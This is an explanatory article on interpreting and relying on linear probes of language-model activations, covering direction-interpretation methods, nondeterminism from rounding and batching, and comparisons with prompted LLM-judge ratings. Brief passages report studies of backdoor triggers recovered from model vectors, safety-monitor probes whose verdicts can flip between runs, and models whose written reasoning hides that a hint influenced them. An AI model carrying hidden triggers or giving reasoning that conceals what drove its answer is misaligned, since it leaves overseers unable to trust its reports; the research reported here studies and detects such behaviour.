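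Matching pursuit, which *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) uses to write one activation as a sum of others, can also decompose a probe's weight vector. For example, it can be applied to w = (2, 0, −1) using three stored activations, each scaled to length 1: A = (1, 0, 0), B = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and C = (0, 0.6, −0.8).

1. Compute the dot product of w with each activation. The results are 2, 1.2 and 0.8, so A matches best.
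2. Subtract 2A from w, which leaves (0, 0, −1).
3. Repeat with the remainder. The dot products are now 0, 0 and 0.8, so C matches best. Subtracting 0.8C leaves (0, −0.48, −0.36).

The sum 2A + 0.8C accounts for 93% of the squared length of w. The probe's score for a new text is therefore roughly 2(A · x) + 0.8(C · x), where x is the text's activation. A reader can see what the probe compares new texts with by reading the two source texts for A and C.

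Leask and Al Moubayed also report that their probes are unaffected when the whole activation space is rotated, stretched or shifted. They found that some probes stopped working after further training of the model partly because the training had transformed the space in this way. But a list of ten texts still doesn't name the direction's meaning, because each text has a topic, a style and a length, and the decomposition doesn't indicate which of these the activation contributes to the score.

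### Tracing what produces the score

Researchers developed circuit tracing to find which internal features lead a model to predict a particular token. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) use it to trace a probe's score instead. They replace the model's multilayer perceptrons with a transcoder, a network that approximates each perceptron's output as a sum of a few features. This makes the paths between features linear, so they can calculate how much each feature contributes to the score for a given prompt. They assemble the features into a graph that runs from the early layers to the probe, then read the texts that most strongly activate the main features.

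For four probes on the model Gemma 2 2B, the features only partly matched the names.

| Probe | What some of the main features respond to |
|---|---|
| Toxicity | Insults about mental capacity; expletives and slurs |
| Sentiment | Superlatives, even in factual proper names; the kind of text, whether positive or negative |
| Reasoning | Comparisons of two alternatives, such as "formal or casual" |
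| Truthfulness | Names of cities and countries; factual claims in the style of news agencies |

The most informative sentiment feature appeared in 87 of 100 prompts and was almost equally active in positive and negative ones. The place-name feature makes sense given training statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", but it could hardly help with false statements about chemistry.

To test the graphs, Palit and colleagues switched off features that contributed to the probe's score but not to the next token. The average toxicity score fell from 102.5 to 41.3, and the predicted token never changed. The truthfulness score fell less, from 41.9 to 29.8, and the token changed in a quarter of cases. In a second model, Llama 3.2 1B, the same procedure left the truthfulness score unchanged, so the graph for that model did not show what produces the score. The method also can't show features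 that the transcoder merges or omits.

### Training a model to describe the direction

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced natural-language autoencoders in 2026 to turn activations into English without human labels. Šekrst and Geld describe how they work. One copy of the language model, the verbaliser, receives an activation h in place of a word and writes a description of it in four or five short fragments. A second copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one h came from. It reads the description and produces a new vector ĥ. Training rewards the verbaliser when ĥ is close to h. This goal does not require readable English, so both copies first learn from summaries written by Claude, and a penalty keeps the verbaliser near that style.

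The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the mean activation. It was about 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models.

Šekrst and Geld object that this measure compares vectors, not claims. A description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. The original researchers also tested some descriptions in other ways. In one test, a model was writing a couplet, and the description mentioned a plan to end the line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the word to "mouse", reconstructed an activation from each version of the description, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. The evidence linking the description to the model's behaviour comes from this intervention, not from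 the reconstruction.

Descriptions also contain false claims. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the rate of false claims in the original work did not fall with training. Claims about a general theme were more often correct than specific ones, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that standard training made descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour but also added more and more unsupported details. Chen's alternative, which rewards a description for conveying the whole range of activations that fit it, slowed this growth. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that long training could hurt performance on practical tests, such as detecting whether a hint had misled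 a model.

These errors are harder to catch when the description is of a probe's weight vector. A reader can check a description of an activation against the text that produced the activation, but a weight vector has no source text or neighbouring tokens.

Researchers also disagree about how much of a description comes from the describer's own knowledge. In one of De Schamphelaere and colleagues' tests, the activation came from a question about the capital of the largest island nation, which the studied model answered with Jakarta. None of the autoencoder's eight descriptions mentioned Indonesia, and the one printed in the paper suggests Australia or New Zealand. A describer that detects a geography question can add a plausible country whether or not the activation contains one.

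### Generating texts that excite the direction

De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained a language model to write example texts for a direction instead of describing it. The model was a copy of the one under study, Qwen3.6-27B, with the direction inserted into one of its early layers. They first trained the copy on 8 million pairs of directions and texts. They then had it write its own texts and ran the unmodified model on them. The reward was the highest cosine between the direction and the unmodified model's activations near the end of each text.

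Anyone with access to the model can check an example text by running the model on it and computing the score. On average, a single generated text matched an activation with a cosine of 0.76, compared with 0.57 for the best passage in the 10-million-token corpus.

To test whether a method's outputs reveal a concept, the team built a difference-of-means direction for each concept from 48 texts with the concept and 48 without it. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, saw eight outputs from one method and tried to pick the right concept from ten of the same genre, so guessing would be correct 10% of the time. A further test used 119 directions trained by optimisation to steer the model towards a behaviour or trait, such as narcissism.

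| Method (% correct) | Text concepts (334) | Code (128) | Mathematics (38) | Trained behaviours (119) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated examples | 95.8 | 69.5 | 42.1 | 83.7 |
| Natural-language autoencoder | 92.8 | 67.2 | 50.0 | 85.7 |
| J-lens (one list of ten tokens) | 85.3 | 48.4 | 23.7 | 71.4 |
| Corpus search | 61.4 | 21.1 | 31.6 | 51.3 |
| New texts with the concept | 99.4 | 82.8 | 50.0 | 99.2 |

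The difference between generated examples and the autoencoder on text concepts could be due to chance (p = 0.06), but both clearly beat the J-lens and corpus search. The bottom row shows how well the judge did with genuine examples of the concept. In mathematics the judge identified only half of them, so the low scores there partly reflect the difficulty of the task.

### From known concepts to fitted weights

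These results don't carry over directly to probes, because the ten options always included the right answer, and someone checking an unfamiliar probe has no such list. If the probe detected formal style, a judge offered only ten topics would have to pick a wrong one.

None of the directions came from a fitted probe, either. Mehrafarin and Konstas avoided using probe weights for their own directions because the weights differ from the change in activations and change with the training questions. Two fits of the same probe on different questions might therefore receive different descriptions.

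Two experiments by De Schamphelaere and colleagues used directions that work like probe weights, though the team did not test fitted probes. One experiment used backdoors, which are small additions to the model that make it produce certain words after a trigger. Each backdoor contains a "read" vector, whose dot product with the incoming activation determines how strongly the backdoor acts. For 32 ordinary-word triggers, 69% of the generated texts named the trigger, compared with 49% of the passages from corpus search. The 69% is an upper bound, because the team tried each vector with both signs and kept the better result. For three-digit codes, none of the generated texts contained the trigger.

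In an earlier run, all the triggers appeared in the same sentence frame during training, and the method recovered far fewer of them. The texts often named the words the backdoor produces rather than the triggers. The training data had changed what the vector responded to, as can happen with a probe.

The other experiment used the encoder vectors of sparse autoencoder features, which are also filters. The best of eight generated texts activated the feature 89% of the time, but only 62% of the time among the rarest quarter of features. The method failed far more often on features for lists and tables than on features for topics. Probes for rare concepts or formatting may therefore be hard to interpret this way. The method may also work less well on probes than these results suggest, because the text generator was trained on encoder vectors from another dictionary and never on probe weights.

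A high score doesn't guarantee that a text reveals the meaning, either. Each backdoor also has a "write" vector, which pushes the model towards the hidden words. For the word triggers, 85% of the generated texts named the hidden words, although their cosines with the vector were no higher than those of the best corpus matches for random directions. The passages found by corpus search had slightly higher cosines, but only 2% of them named the words.

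Texts can strongly activate a direction yet cover too little of what activates it. Descriptions based on generated texts matched 38% of the new passages that activated a feature, against 71% for descriptions based on corpus passages. The descriptions based on generated texts correctly excluded 99% of the passages that did not activate the feature, against 91% for the others. De Schamphelaere and colleagues attribute the narrow coverage partly to a reward that favours the single best match over variety.

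For one feature, the top generated texts all described an analysis that identified dozens or "numerous" known compounds, and some activated the feature more strongly than anything in the corpus. The corpus passages reported discoveries more generally, including disease genes and drug targets. A researcher who read only the generated texts would have named the feature after chemical analysis.

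## Does a probe give the same score every time?

A linear probe has no random step, so the same activation always gives the same score. A language model asked twice for a rating may answer 3 and then 5, but this randomness comes from sampling the answer, which is optional. The network's activations can also vary slightly between runs on the same input, which can affect both the probe's score and the model's rating.

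### How a prompted model arrives at a rating

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, set out the steps. The model first computes a number called a logit for every token t in its vocabulary:

z_t = u_t·h + b_t

Here u_t is the token's stored vector, h is the final activation at the last position of the prompt, and b_t is a bias. Each logit therefore has the same form as a linear probe's score. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

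p_t = e^(z_t/T) / (sum of e^(z_v/T) over all tokens v)

T is the temperature. A high temperature evens out the probabilities, and a low one concentrates them on the token with the highest logit.

Suppose a prompt asks for a rating from 1 to 5, and at T = 1 the model gives the tokens "3", "4" and "5" probabilities of 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25. There are three common ways to get a score from these probabilities. Sampling draws a random number between 0 and 1 and returns 3 if it falls below 0.30, 4 if it falls between 0.30 and 0.75, and 5 otherwise. Greedy choice returns the most probable rating, 4. The expected rating is the average of the ratings weighted by their probabilities, which here is 3 × 0.30 + 4 × 0.45 + 5 × 0.25 = 3.95.

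| Temperature | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Chance that two samples agree | Greedy rating | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 42% | 4 | 3.92 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 36% | 4 | 3.95 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 34% | 4 | 3.97 |

A prompted score is random only if the rating is sampled. The logits fully determine the greedy and expected ratings. A sampled rating also repeats exactly if the logits are the same and the random-number generator starts from the same seed. Software can't divide the logits by a temperature of zero, so it usually treats that setting as a request for greedy choice.

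The expected rating also keeps information that greedy choice discards. If a second text had probabilities of 0.05, 0.55 and 0.40 for ratings of 3, 4 and 5, its greedy rating would still be 4, but its expected rating would be 4.35. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared how often the two methods picked the response that people preferred. The expected value was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. On one benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B rated responses one at a time from 1 to 9, without reasoning first. Its greedy ratings tied on 35% of the pairs, and using expected ratings instead raised accuracy from 72.2% to 79.3%.

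For yes-or-no questions, *Auditing the Judge* (2026) divides the probability of YES by the combined probability of YES and NO. If each answer is a single token, the result at T = 1 is σ(z_YES − z_NO). This is a logistic probe on the final activation with weights u_YES − u_NO. A trained probe gets its weights from labelled examples instead, and it can read any layer.

These methods require the token probabilities, which not every provider gives. *Auditing the Judge* had to allow for a commercial interface that returned them for only the top 20 tokens. Without the probabilities, a user can approximate the expected rating by averaging sampled ratings. In the worked example, single samples have a standard deviation of 0.74 at T = 1, so the average of 100 samples has a standard error of about 0.07.

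If the model writes out its reasoning before the rating, the probabilities also depend on that text. Wang and colleagues found that reasoning first made the distribution narrower. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's ratings on the same benchmark was 0.10 without reasoning and 0.04 with it. Even if the distribution is narrow after one piece of reasoning, the next run could produce different reasoning and a different rating.

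*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) tests the effect of temperature by having a model score 30 prompt-response pairs five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of the repeated scores was 1.01 at temperature 1, 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.07 at zero. The average scores ranked the responses about equally well at all three temperatures. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), which tests models as essay markers, the sampling temperature of 0.7 accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation between repeated scores, depending on the model. For most of the models, some variation therefore remained at temperature zero.

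### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same answer

Computers store these numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives a sum that rounds to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that gives a sum that rounds to 1 again. In the 32-bit format float32, both orders give the same result.

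The order can change with the number of requests a server is handling. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, whose size changes with demand. Kernels, the programs that do the arithmetic on the graphics processor (GPU), may divide a long sum differently for different batch sizes, so the logits for a prompt can depend on how busy the server is. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis in which Thinking Machines Lab identifies this as the main reason that hosted models' outputs vary at temperature zero. The lab rejects the common explanation that parallel calculations finish in an unpredictable order.

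A kernel is batch-invariant if it gives a request the same output whatever else is in the batch. According to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 runs of one prompt gave 80 different completions with ordinary kernels, while all 1,000 completions were identical with batch-invariant ones.

Rounding changes the output when two tokens are almost equally probable. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the word "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, while in another "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The two runs produced different text from that point on. The team ran four models with greedy decoding under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy on a 30-problem mathematics contest had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points (fewer than three problems) in bfloat16 and zero in float32.

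Expected ratings also vary, but more smoothly. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran prompts 50 times alongside varying other prompts and recorded the token probabilities. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 moved noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed. The logits moved by similar amounts throughout, but the softmax function flattens out at both ends, so the same shift in logits changes the probability less there. If ratings 3, 4 and 5 have probabilities of 0.41, 0.42 and 0.17, and rounding moves 0.02 from 4 to 3, the greedy rating drops from 4 to 3, but the expected rating only falls from 3.76 to 3.74.

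Long outputs give small differences more chances to grow. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, using a fixed model version at temperature zero. Each verdict was a win for one model or a tie. When GPT-4.1 reasoned before its verdict, repeating the default setup changed the verdict on 21.2% of prompts. When it returned only a label, 2.0% to 7.0% of verdicts changed, depending on the setup. The label-only instructions also differed in other ways, so output length may not explain the whole gap.

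Controlling the batch size does not always make results repeatable. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) studies requests sent one at a time and attributes differences in their results to the reuse of stored calculations for the beginning of a prompt. Results can also depend on how many GPUs share the model. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* addresses this by fixing the order of addition within and across GPUs.

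Operators can avoid much of this variation, but doing so slows inference. In the serving software vLLM, they have to switch on batch invariance, according to its *Batch Invariance* documentation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34%, compared with 62% for the earlier implementation by Thinking Machines Lab. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed a repeatable answer cut its batch's throughput by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) proposes reducing the slowdown by padding each batch to a standard size, so that most of the fast kernels can stay in use.

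### A test of 768 probes

Rounding changes the activations as well as the logits, so it can also change a probe's score. In the three-entry example from the first section, the products 3 and −0.5 and the bias of −0.5 gave a score of 2. If each entry of the activation changed by up to 1%, the score could change by at most 0.035. A score of 2 would stay positive, but a score of 0.01 might not.

In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured how often this happens. The study ran Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 4B with batches of 4, 8 and 16 requests in float32, bfloat16 and float16, a 16-bit format with finer steps than bfloat16. The models generated text by greedy decoding, and Khatri saved activations from four layers at the last prompt token and at the 5th, 10th and 20th generated tokens. The probes predicted whether a film review was positive or whether a text message was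 spam.

Khatri trained one logistic probe and two small neural networks for each combination of model, task, format, layer and position, using activations from batches of 4. This gave 768 probes, a third of them linear. The total excludes Gemma in float16, because its activations exceeded the largest number the format can store, which left no valid data to train on. Khatri then tested each probe, without retraining, on activations from the other batch sizes and formats.

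In bfloat16, changing only the batch size typically moved the activations of the two larger models by about 1% of their length, and Gemma's by about half as much. Float16 cut the movement to about an eighth, consistent with its finer rounding. In float32, the prompt activations of Llama and Qwen were almost always bit-for-bit identical across batch sizes, while Gemma's differed by less than a millionth of their length. The noise did not build up in one direction as the batch grew.

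A probe's accuracy at the last prompt token never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points in 1,392 tests. Khatri also compared individual verdicts between pairs of runs that differed in batch size, format or both, making 488,070 comparisons at each position.

| Position of the activation | All verdicts that changed | Where the generated tokens matched | Where the generated tokens diverged | Average change in accuracy (points) |
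|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.04 |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 |

At the prompt, where both runs processed the same text, 0.076% of verdicts changed. When both runs used float32 and differed only in batch size, none of the 201,960 verdicts changed at any position, and the generated tokens were identical.

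During generation, rounding affected the verdicts mostly by changing the text. Changing the batch size in bfloat16 altered the first generated token in 2.1% of cases, and at the 20th token, a quarter of the paired runs differed. Verdicts changed in up to 12.9% of cases where the tokens differed, but in only 0.12% to 0.15% of cases where they matched. Differences in the text may also explain some of the changes in the matching cases, because Khatri compared tokens only at the recorded positions and could have missed a brief divergence between those positions.

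The labels described the review or message in the prompt, which was the same in both runs, so the right answer didn't change when the verdict did. For a probe that monitors the response itself, the right answer might change, because one response could contain something harmful and the other not. Khatri recommends that operators of such probes use batch-invariant generation, run the finished text through the model again under fixed conditions before scoring it, or measure how often their own verdicts change.

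### Why accuracy hid the changes

A probe's verdicts can change between runs with little effect on its accuracy, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose that between two runs on the same 1,000 texts, 15 verdicts go from right to wrong and 13 from wrong to right. Then 28 verdicts have changed, but accuracy has fallen by only 0.2 percentage points. In Khatri's study, the share of changed verdicts was twice the change in accuracy at the prompt and nine times the change in accuracy at the 20th generated token.

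The changes also nearly cancelled out. At the 20th token, 6,671 verdicts went from negative to positive and 6,813 from positive to negative, so the total number of alarms hardly changed. The AUROC changed by at most 0.05 percentage points because the ranking of most texts stayed the same. The changes in Yorke's comparisons nearly cancelled out too. Between the first two runs of the default setup, 105 outcomes changed, 56 in favour of one model and 49 in favour of the other, and the overall score changed by about one point out of 100.

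Stable accuracy may be enough to choose between two probes, but someone whose account a monitor has flagged needs that verdict to be repeatable. Khatri therefore recommends reporting agreement on individual examples as well as accuracy.

The same change of batch size in bfloat16 altered 0.14% of probe verdicts at the prompt and 2.1% of the model's own next tokens. According to Khatri, the probe verdicts changed less often because most texts lie far from a probe's threshold, while the two most likely next tokens are often nearly tied. This 15-fold difference doesn't necessarily apply to prompted scores, because the next tokens were continuations of ordinary text, not ratings, and an expected rating doesn't jump when two tokens swap places.

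The tasks were also easy, with probes reaching about 85% to 99% accuracy at the prompt, and the batches were small for a commercial service. Safety probes often work on harder cases with scores closer to the threshold, so their verdicts may change more often. The comparisons of individual verdicts covered only 72 of the 768 probes, those trained on the last layer in float32. On generated text, the linear probes' accuracy changed by an average of 0.33 percentage points, slightly more than the 0.24 and 0.28 for the neural networks.

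### Retraining, new models and wrong answers

Khatri's low rates apply to a probe whose weights stay fixed. Retraining a probe on different examples changes its weights, as the cosines between refitted probes showed, and can change its verdict on the same activation. Two probes that are each 95% accurate can disagree on up to 10% of texts if their errors fall on different texts. Khatri trained each probe with only one random seed, so the study can't show whether retraining changes more verdicts than rounding does. A developer can avoid this variation by reusing stored weights, as long as the model stays the same.

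A new version of the model may represent the concept along a different direction. If its activations have a different number of entries, the old formula can't be applied at all. Further training of the same model was enough to stop some of Leask and Al Moubayed's probes from working. When this happens, the developer has to collect new activations, refit the probe and choose a new threshold.

A prompt is easier to reuse on a new model than a probe, but the same method of obtaining the score may not work there. Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting, according to the model gateway OpenRouter, so users can't request greedy decoding. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* says that users can't turn off that model's thinking, so each rating may follow newly generated reasoning.

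A score can be repeatable and stable without being correct. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), a language model marked 60 scripts of physics essays six times at temperature zero. No script got the same total in every run, and only about 10% of the marks for individual essays were identical. The model still ranked the essays in much the same order each time, with a correlation of about 0.85, but its correlation with the human ranking was only about 0.1. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) therefore measures a model's agreement with itself separately from its agreement with people.

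Averaging repeated scores reduces random variation but leaves any consistent error in place. *LLM Judges as Raters* found that some of its essay markers were consistently too harsh or too lenient, and describes them as "precise about scores that are wrong". A probe trained on data in which the harmful requests happened to be longer could mistake every long, harmless request for a harmful one, even when its scores are computed in float32.

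## How does a probe's score compare with the model's own answer?

A researcher can judge whether a text is toxic or a summary is fluent by training a probe on a language model's activations or by asking the model for a rating. In studies that tried both on the same texts, sometimes the probe did better and sometimes the model's rating did. When the probe does better, part of its advantage usually comes from its training labels, which the prompted model never received.

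### What a reader can check

A prompt defines the quality being rated in words, so anyone who reads English can dispute the definition. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses a fluency prompt that specifies sentences without formatting problems, capitalisation errors or obvious grammatical mistakes, and describes each rating from 1 to 5. A reader could object, for instance, that capitalisation hardly matters. A researcher can also prompt the model to give reasons for its rating.

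Those reasons may not have produced the rating. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) compared the written reasoning of three models with the strategies that linear probes detected in their activations. One test added a misleading hint to multiple-choice questions. When the probe indicated that the hint had influenced a model, the model acknowledged this in its written reasoning only 23% to 29% of the time. In another test, the models multiplied two-digit numbers in written steps. Qwen3 8B wrote arithmetically consistent steps in 82% of cases, but in more than a quarter of those the probe indicated that the answer came from direct recall.

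This evidence is limited by the accuracy of the probes, which was 83% to 91% on held-out examples. However, the probes' labels came from the models' behaviour. For multiplication, Hong and colleagues changed an intermediate result in the written steps and checked whether the final sum changed with it.

Readers can check how a probe calculates its score, but not what definition of the concept it learned. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) defines a high-stakes conversation as one in which a model's output could have substantial real-world consequences. The probe isn't given this definition and learns instead from texts that GPT-4o wrote and then rated for stakes from 1 to 10, after the team removed texts rated from 4 to 7 or with low confidence. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may simply reproduce GPT-4o's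 interpretation of the term, although human annotators largely agreed with its labels.

Labels with the same name can differ greatly. Experts and crowd workers followed the same instructions when they rated the summaries that Haldar's team used, but their median coherence ratings had an agreement score of only 0.02, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Two "coherence" probes trained on these two sets of ratings would measure different things, and a reader could not tell from the probes' formulas which one was trained on the experts' ratings.

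### How much prompted ratings move

Even with a fixed definition, a prompted rating depends on which numbers the scale allows. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, had five models rate 11,700 texts for political leaning, sentiment or toxicity on 16 scales. The scales differed in the number of points, whether they allowed fractions, and whether they included negative numbers. The team converted all ratings to a 0 to 1 range and compared pairs of scales that differed in only one respect.

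| What changed in the scale | Average shift in the score | Texts that changed category |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions or whole numbers | 0.098 | 19.2% |
| Number of points | 0.098 | 18.2% |
| Negative numbers or none | 0.085 | 20.3% |

The categories were the lower, middle and upper thirds of the range. Rounding explains some of the movement, because a three-point scale allows only 0, 0.5 and 1. If scores were spread evenly, rounding them to those values would shift them by 0.125 on average, close to the 0.146 that Jo and colleagues measured. On a 21-point scale, rounding would account for only about 0.013, but the measured shift was 0.078. The models also sampled their ratings, so some of the movement may be ordinary variation between runs.

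Toxicity ratings were the least stable, with 29% to 40% of texts switching category depending on the change in scale, compared with 13% to 15% for political leaning and 8% to 10% for sentiment. Toxicity has a natural zero, and the models seem to have used 0 for "not toxic" even on scales that started at −5. Since 0 is the midpoint of a scale from −5 to +5, a harmless text counted as moderately toxic and a text rated +2 as highly toxic. Survey researchers found in 1991 that negative numbers also change how people interpret the low end of a scale.

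Defining the attribute in more detail did not make the model's ratings more stable. Some prompts included a rubric that split the attribute into several dimensions, which the model had to rate first, but the shifts with and without a rubric differed by at most 0.007. This suggests that the instability comes from turning a judgement into a number, not from a vague definition.

Prompted ratings also tend to bunch at a few numbers. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked models to rate campaign advertisements, statements from congressional hearings and survey answers about immigration on a scale from 1 to 9. Llama 3.3 70B gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8 for negativity, while human comparisons of the same advertisements gave a much smoother spread. Different models' ratings bunched at different numbers and often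 agreed only moderately, even within one model family.

Weighting each rating by its probability, as described in the previous section, improved most results. It did little for Llama 3.3 70B because that model put nearly all the probability on a single number. Without examples in the prompt, Llama's ratings of the advertisements still had a correlation of 0.89 with the human scores, close to the 0.91 for Qwen 2.5 72B. But Llama's typical error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.13 for Qwen. A researcher could use either model to rank the texts, but Llama's larger error makes it unsuitable for measuring the distances between them.

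Averaging several sampled ratings also helps. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, sampled five ratings for each response in a benchmark with human scores. The mean of the five had a correlation with the human scores of 0.666 for GPT-4o and 0.641 for Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 0.635 and 0.593 for the greedy rating. The median and the most frequent rating did less well than the mean.

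Yamauchi and colleagues also removed parts of the prompt. Removing only the scoring criteria lowered GPT-4o's correlation from 0.666 to 0.591, and removing only the reference answer lowered it to 0.638. Removing both lowered it to 0.487 and Llama's to 0.346. GPT-4o's five ratings still agreed with one another almost as well as before, so their consistency did not reveal the loss of accuracy.

Rewording a request for a rating can change a probe's score if the probe reads the activation at the end of the request, because the new wording changes that activation. Haldar's team used probes of this kind but kept the prompts fixed, so their study doesn't show how much different wording would have changed the scores.

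### Two judges and 1,600 summaries

In the most detailed of these comparisons, Haldar and colleagues studied two language models in the role of judge, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 27B. The judges rated 1,600 summaries of news articles from the benchmark SummEval, which contains the output of 16 summarisation systems for each of 100 articles. Three experts had rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria:

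- coherence, which concerns how well the sentences form a whole;
- consistency, which concerns whether the article supports every claim;
- fluency, which concerns the quality of individual sentences;
- relevance, which concerns the choice of content.

The team used the median of the three expert ratings as the correct answer.

Each prompt contained one criterion, its rubric, the summary and, except for fluency, the article. The team computed the expected rating from the judge's probabilities for the tokens "1" to "5", then rounded it to a whole number, which they call the decoded score. In the same run, they saved the layer 53 activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the judge would output its rating. Layer 53 is close to the output in both models.

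They trained probes on 1,280 of the summaries and tested them on the other 320. Each probe computes a weighted sum of its inputs and compares it with four thresholds that separate the five ratings. One version uses the full activation, which has 5,376 entries in Gemma and 5,120 in Qwen. Another uses 42 to 87 features from a sparse autoencoder, chosen because they were active disproportionately often on summaries with high or low expert ratings. The second version is linear in the features but not in the activation, because the autoencoder's encoder is nonlinear.

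The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's α:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same summary, and D_e is the average disagreement between two ratings drawn at random from the whole set. Disagreement is larger when the ratings are further apart on the scale. A negative α means that two ratings of the same summary disagree more, on average, than two random ones.

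The table also includes a control that reads only the judge's five output probabilities.

| Judge and criterion | Decoded score | Trained on output probabilities | Trained on full activation | Trained on selected features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, coherence | 0.500 | 0.511 | 0.679 | 0.681 |
| Gemma, consistency | 0.639 | 0.537 | 0.555 | 0.557 |
| Gemma, fluency | −0.419 | 0.380 | 0.581 | 0.558 |
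| Gemma, relevance | 0.480 | 0.411 | 0.517 | 0.538 |
| Qwen, coherence | 0.590 | 0.521 | 0.679 | 0.683 |
| Qwen, consistency | 0.532 | 0.565 | 0.615 | 0.694 |
| Qwen, fluency | −0.106 | 0.392 | 0.587 | 0.600 |
| Qwen, relevance | 0.521 | 0.355 | 0.578 | 0.592 |

The probe on selected features agreed with the experts better than the decoded score did in seven of the eight cases. The exception was Gemma's consistency ratings, where the decoded score was better by 0.082, about two and a half standard deviations. For relevance, the differences were within two standard deviations, so they could be due to chance.

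Fluency shows the largest difference, with Gemma's agreement rising from −0.419 to 0.558. Despite the negative figure, Gemma's expected ratings, before rounding, had a modest positive rank correlation with the expert ratings (0.251 on Kendall's τ, where 0 means no relation), so it did not prefer the less fluent summaries. Qwen's correlation was 0.299.

Both judges usually rated fluency too low. The experts' median rating was 5 for 86% of the summaries, but Gemma matched the experts on only 13% and Qwen on 25%. Ratings that are too low can make α negative even when a judge ranks the summaries in the same order as the experts. For example, if the experts rate five summaries 5, 5, 5, 5 and 4, and a judge rates them 3, 3, 3, 3 and 2, α is −0.55.

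The prompt may have caused some of the low ratings. Its definition of fluency mentions capitalisation and formatting, and all the summaries in SummEval are in lower case. A judge that marked them down for this would be following its instructions, while the experts evidently gave most of them full marks. Crowd workers also disagreed with the experts, with an α of −0.39.

### How much of the gain comes from the expert labels?

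The probes were trained on 1,280 expert ratings, none of which were given to the judges. A probe could therefore improve on the decoded score just by learning that experts usually give a 5 for fluency. The control tests for this possibility because it was trained on the same ratings but took only the five output probabilities as input.

For Gemma's fluency ratings, the control raised α from −0.419 to 0.380, about 82% of the improvement that the probe on selected features achieved. For Qwen, the share was about 71%. Most of the fluency gain could therefore be obtained by using expert labels to correct the scale of the judges' own output. The remaining gain, 0.178 for Gemma and 0.208 for Qwen, was more than four standard deviations for each model, so the activations held some information about the expert ratings that the control could not extract from the output probabilities.

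Expert labels don't explain every gain. On the other three criteria, the control did worse than the untrained decoded score in four of six cases. For coherence, the probe on selected features beat the better of the control and the decoded score by 0.170 for Gemma and 0.093 for Qwen, so the activation made the main difference on that criterion.

A probe could also score well by learning to recognise a summarisation system's style and predicting the rating that system usually gets. Haldar's team split the summaries at random within each rating level, so summaries of the same article, or from the same system, appeared in both the training and the test set. The team did not keep systems or articles apart because some rating levels would then have had too few examples.

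They offer three arguments against this explanation. First, the identity of the article accounted for almost none of the variation in expert ratings, and the identity of the system for at most 31%. Second, a probe trained on 13 surface properties, such as sentence length and punctuation, reached an α of at most 0.138. Third, a probe that merely recognised systems should predict all four criteria about equally well, but features chosen for a particular criterion always did better than features pooled from all four.

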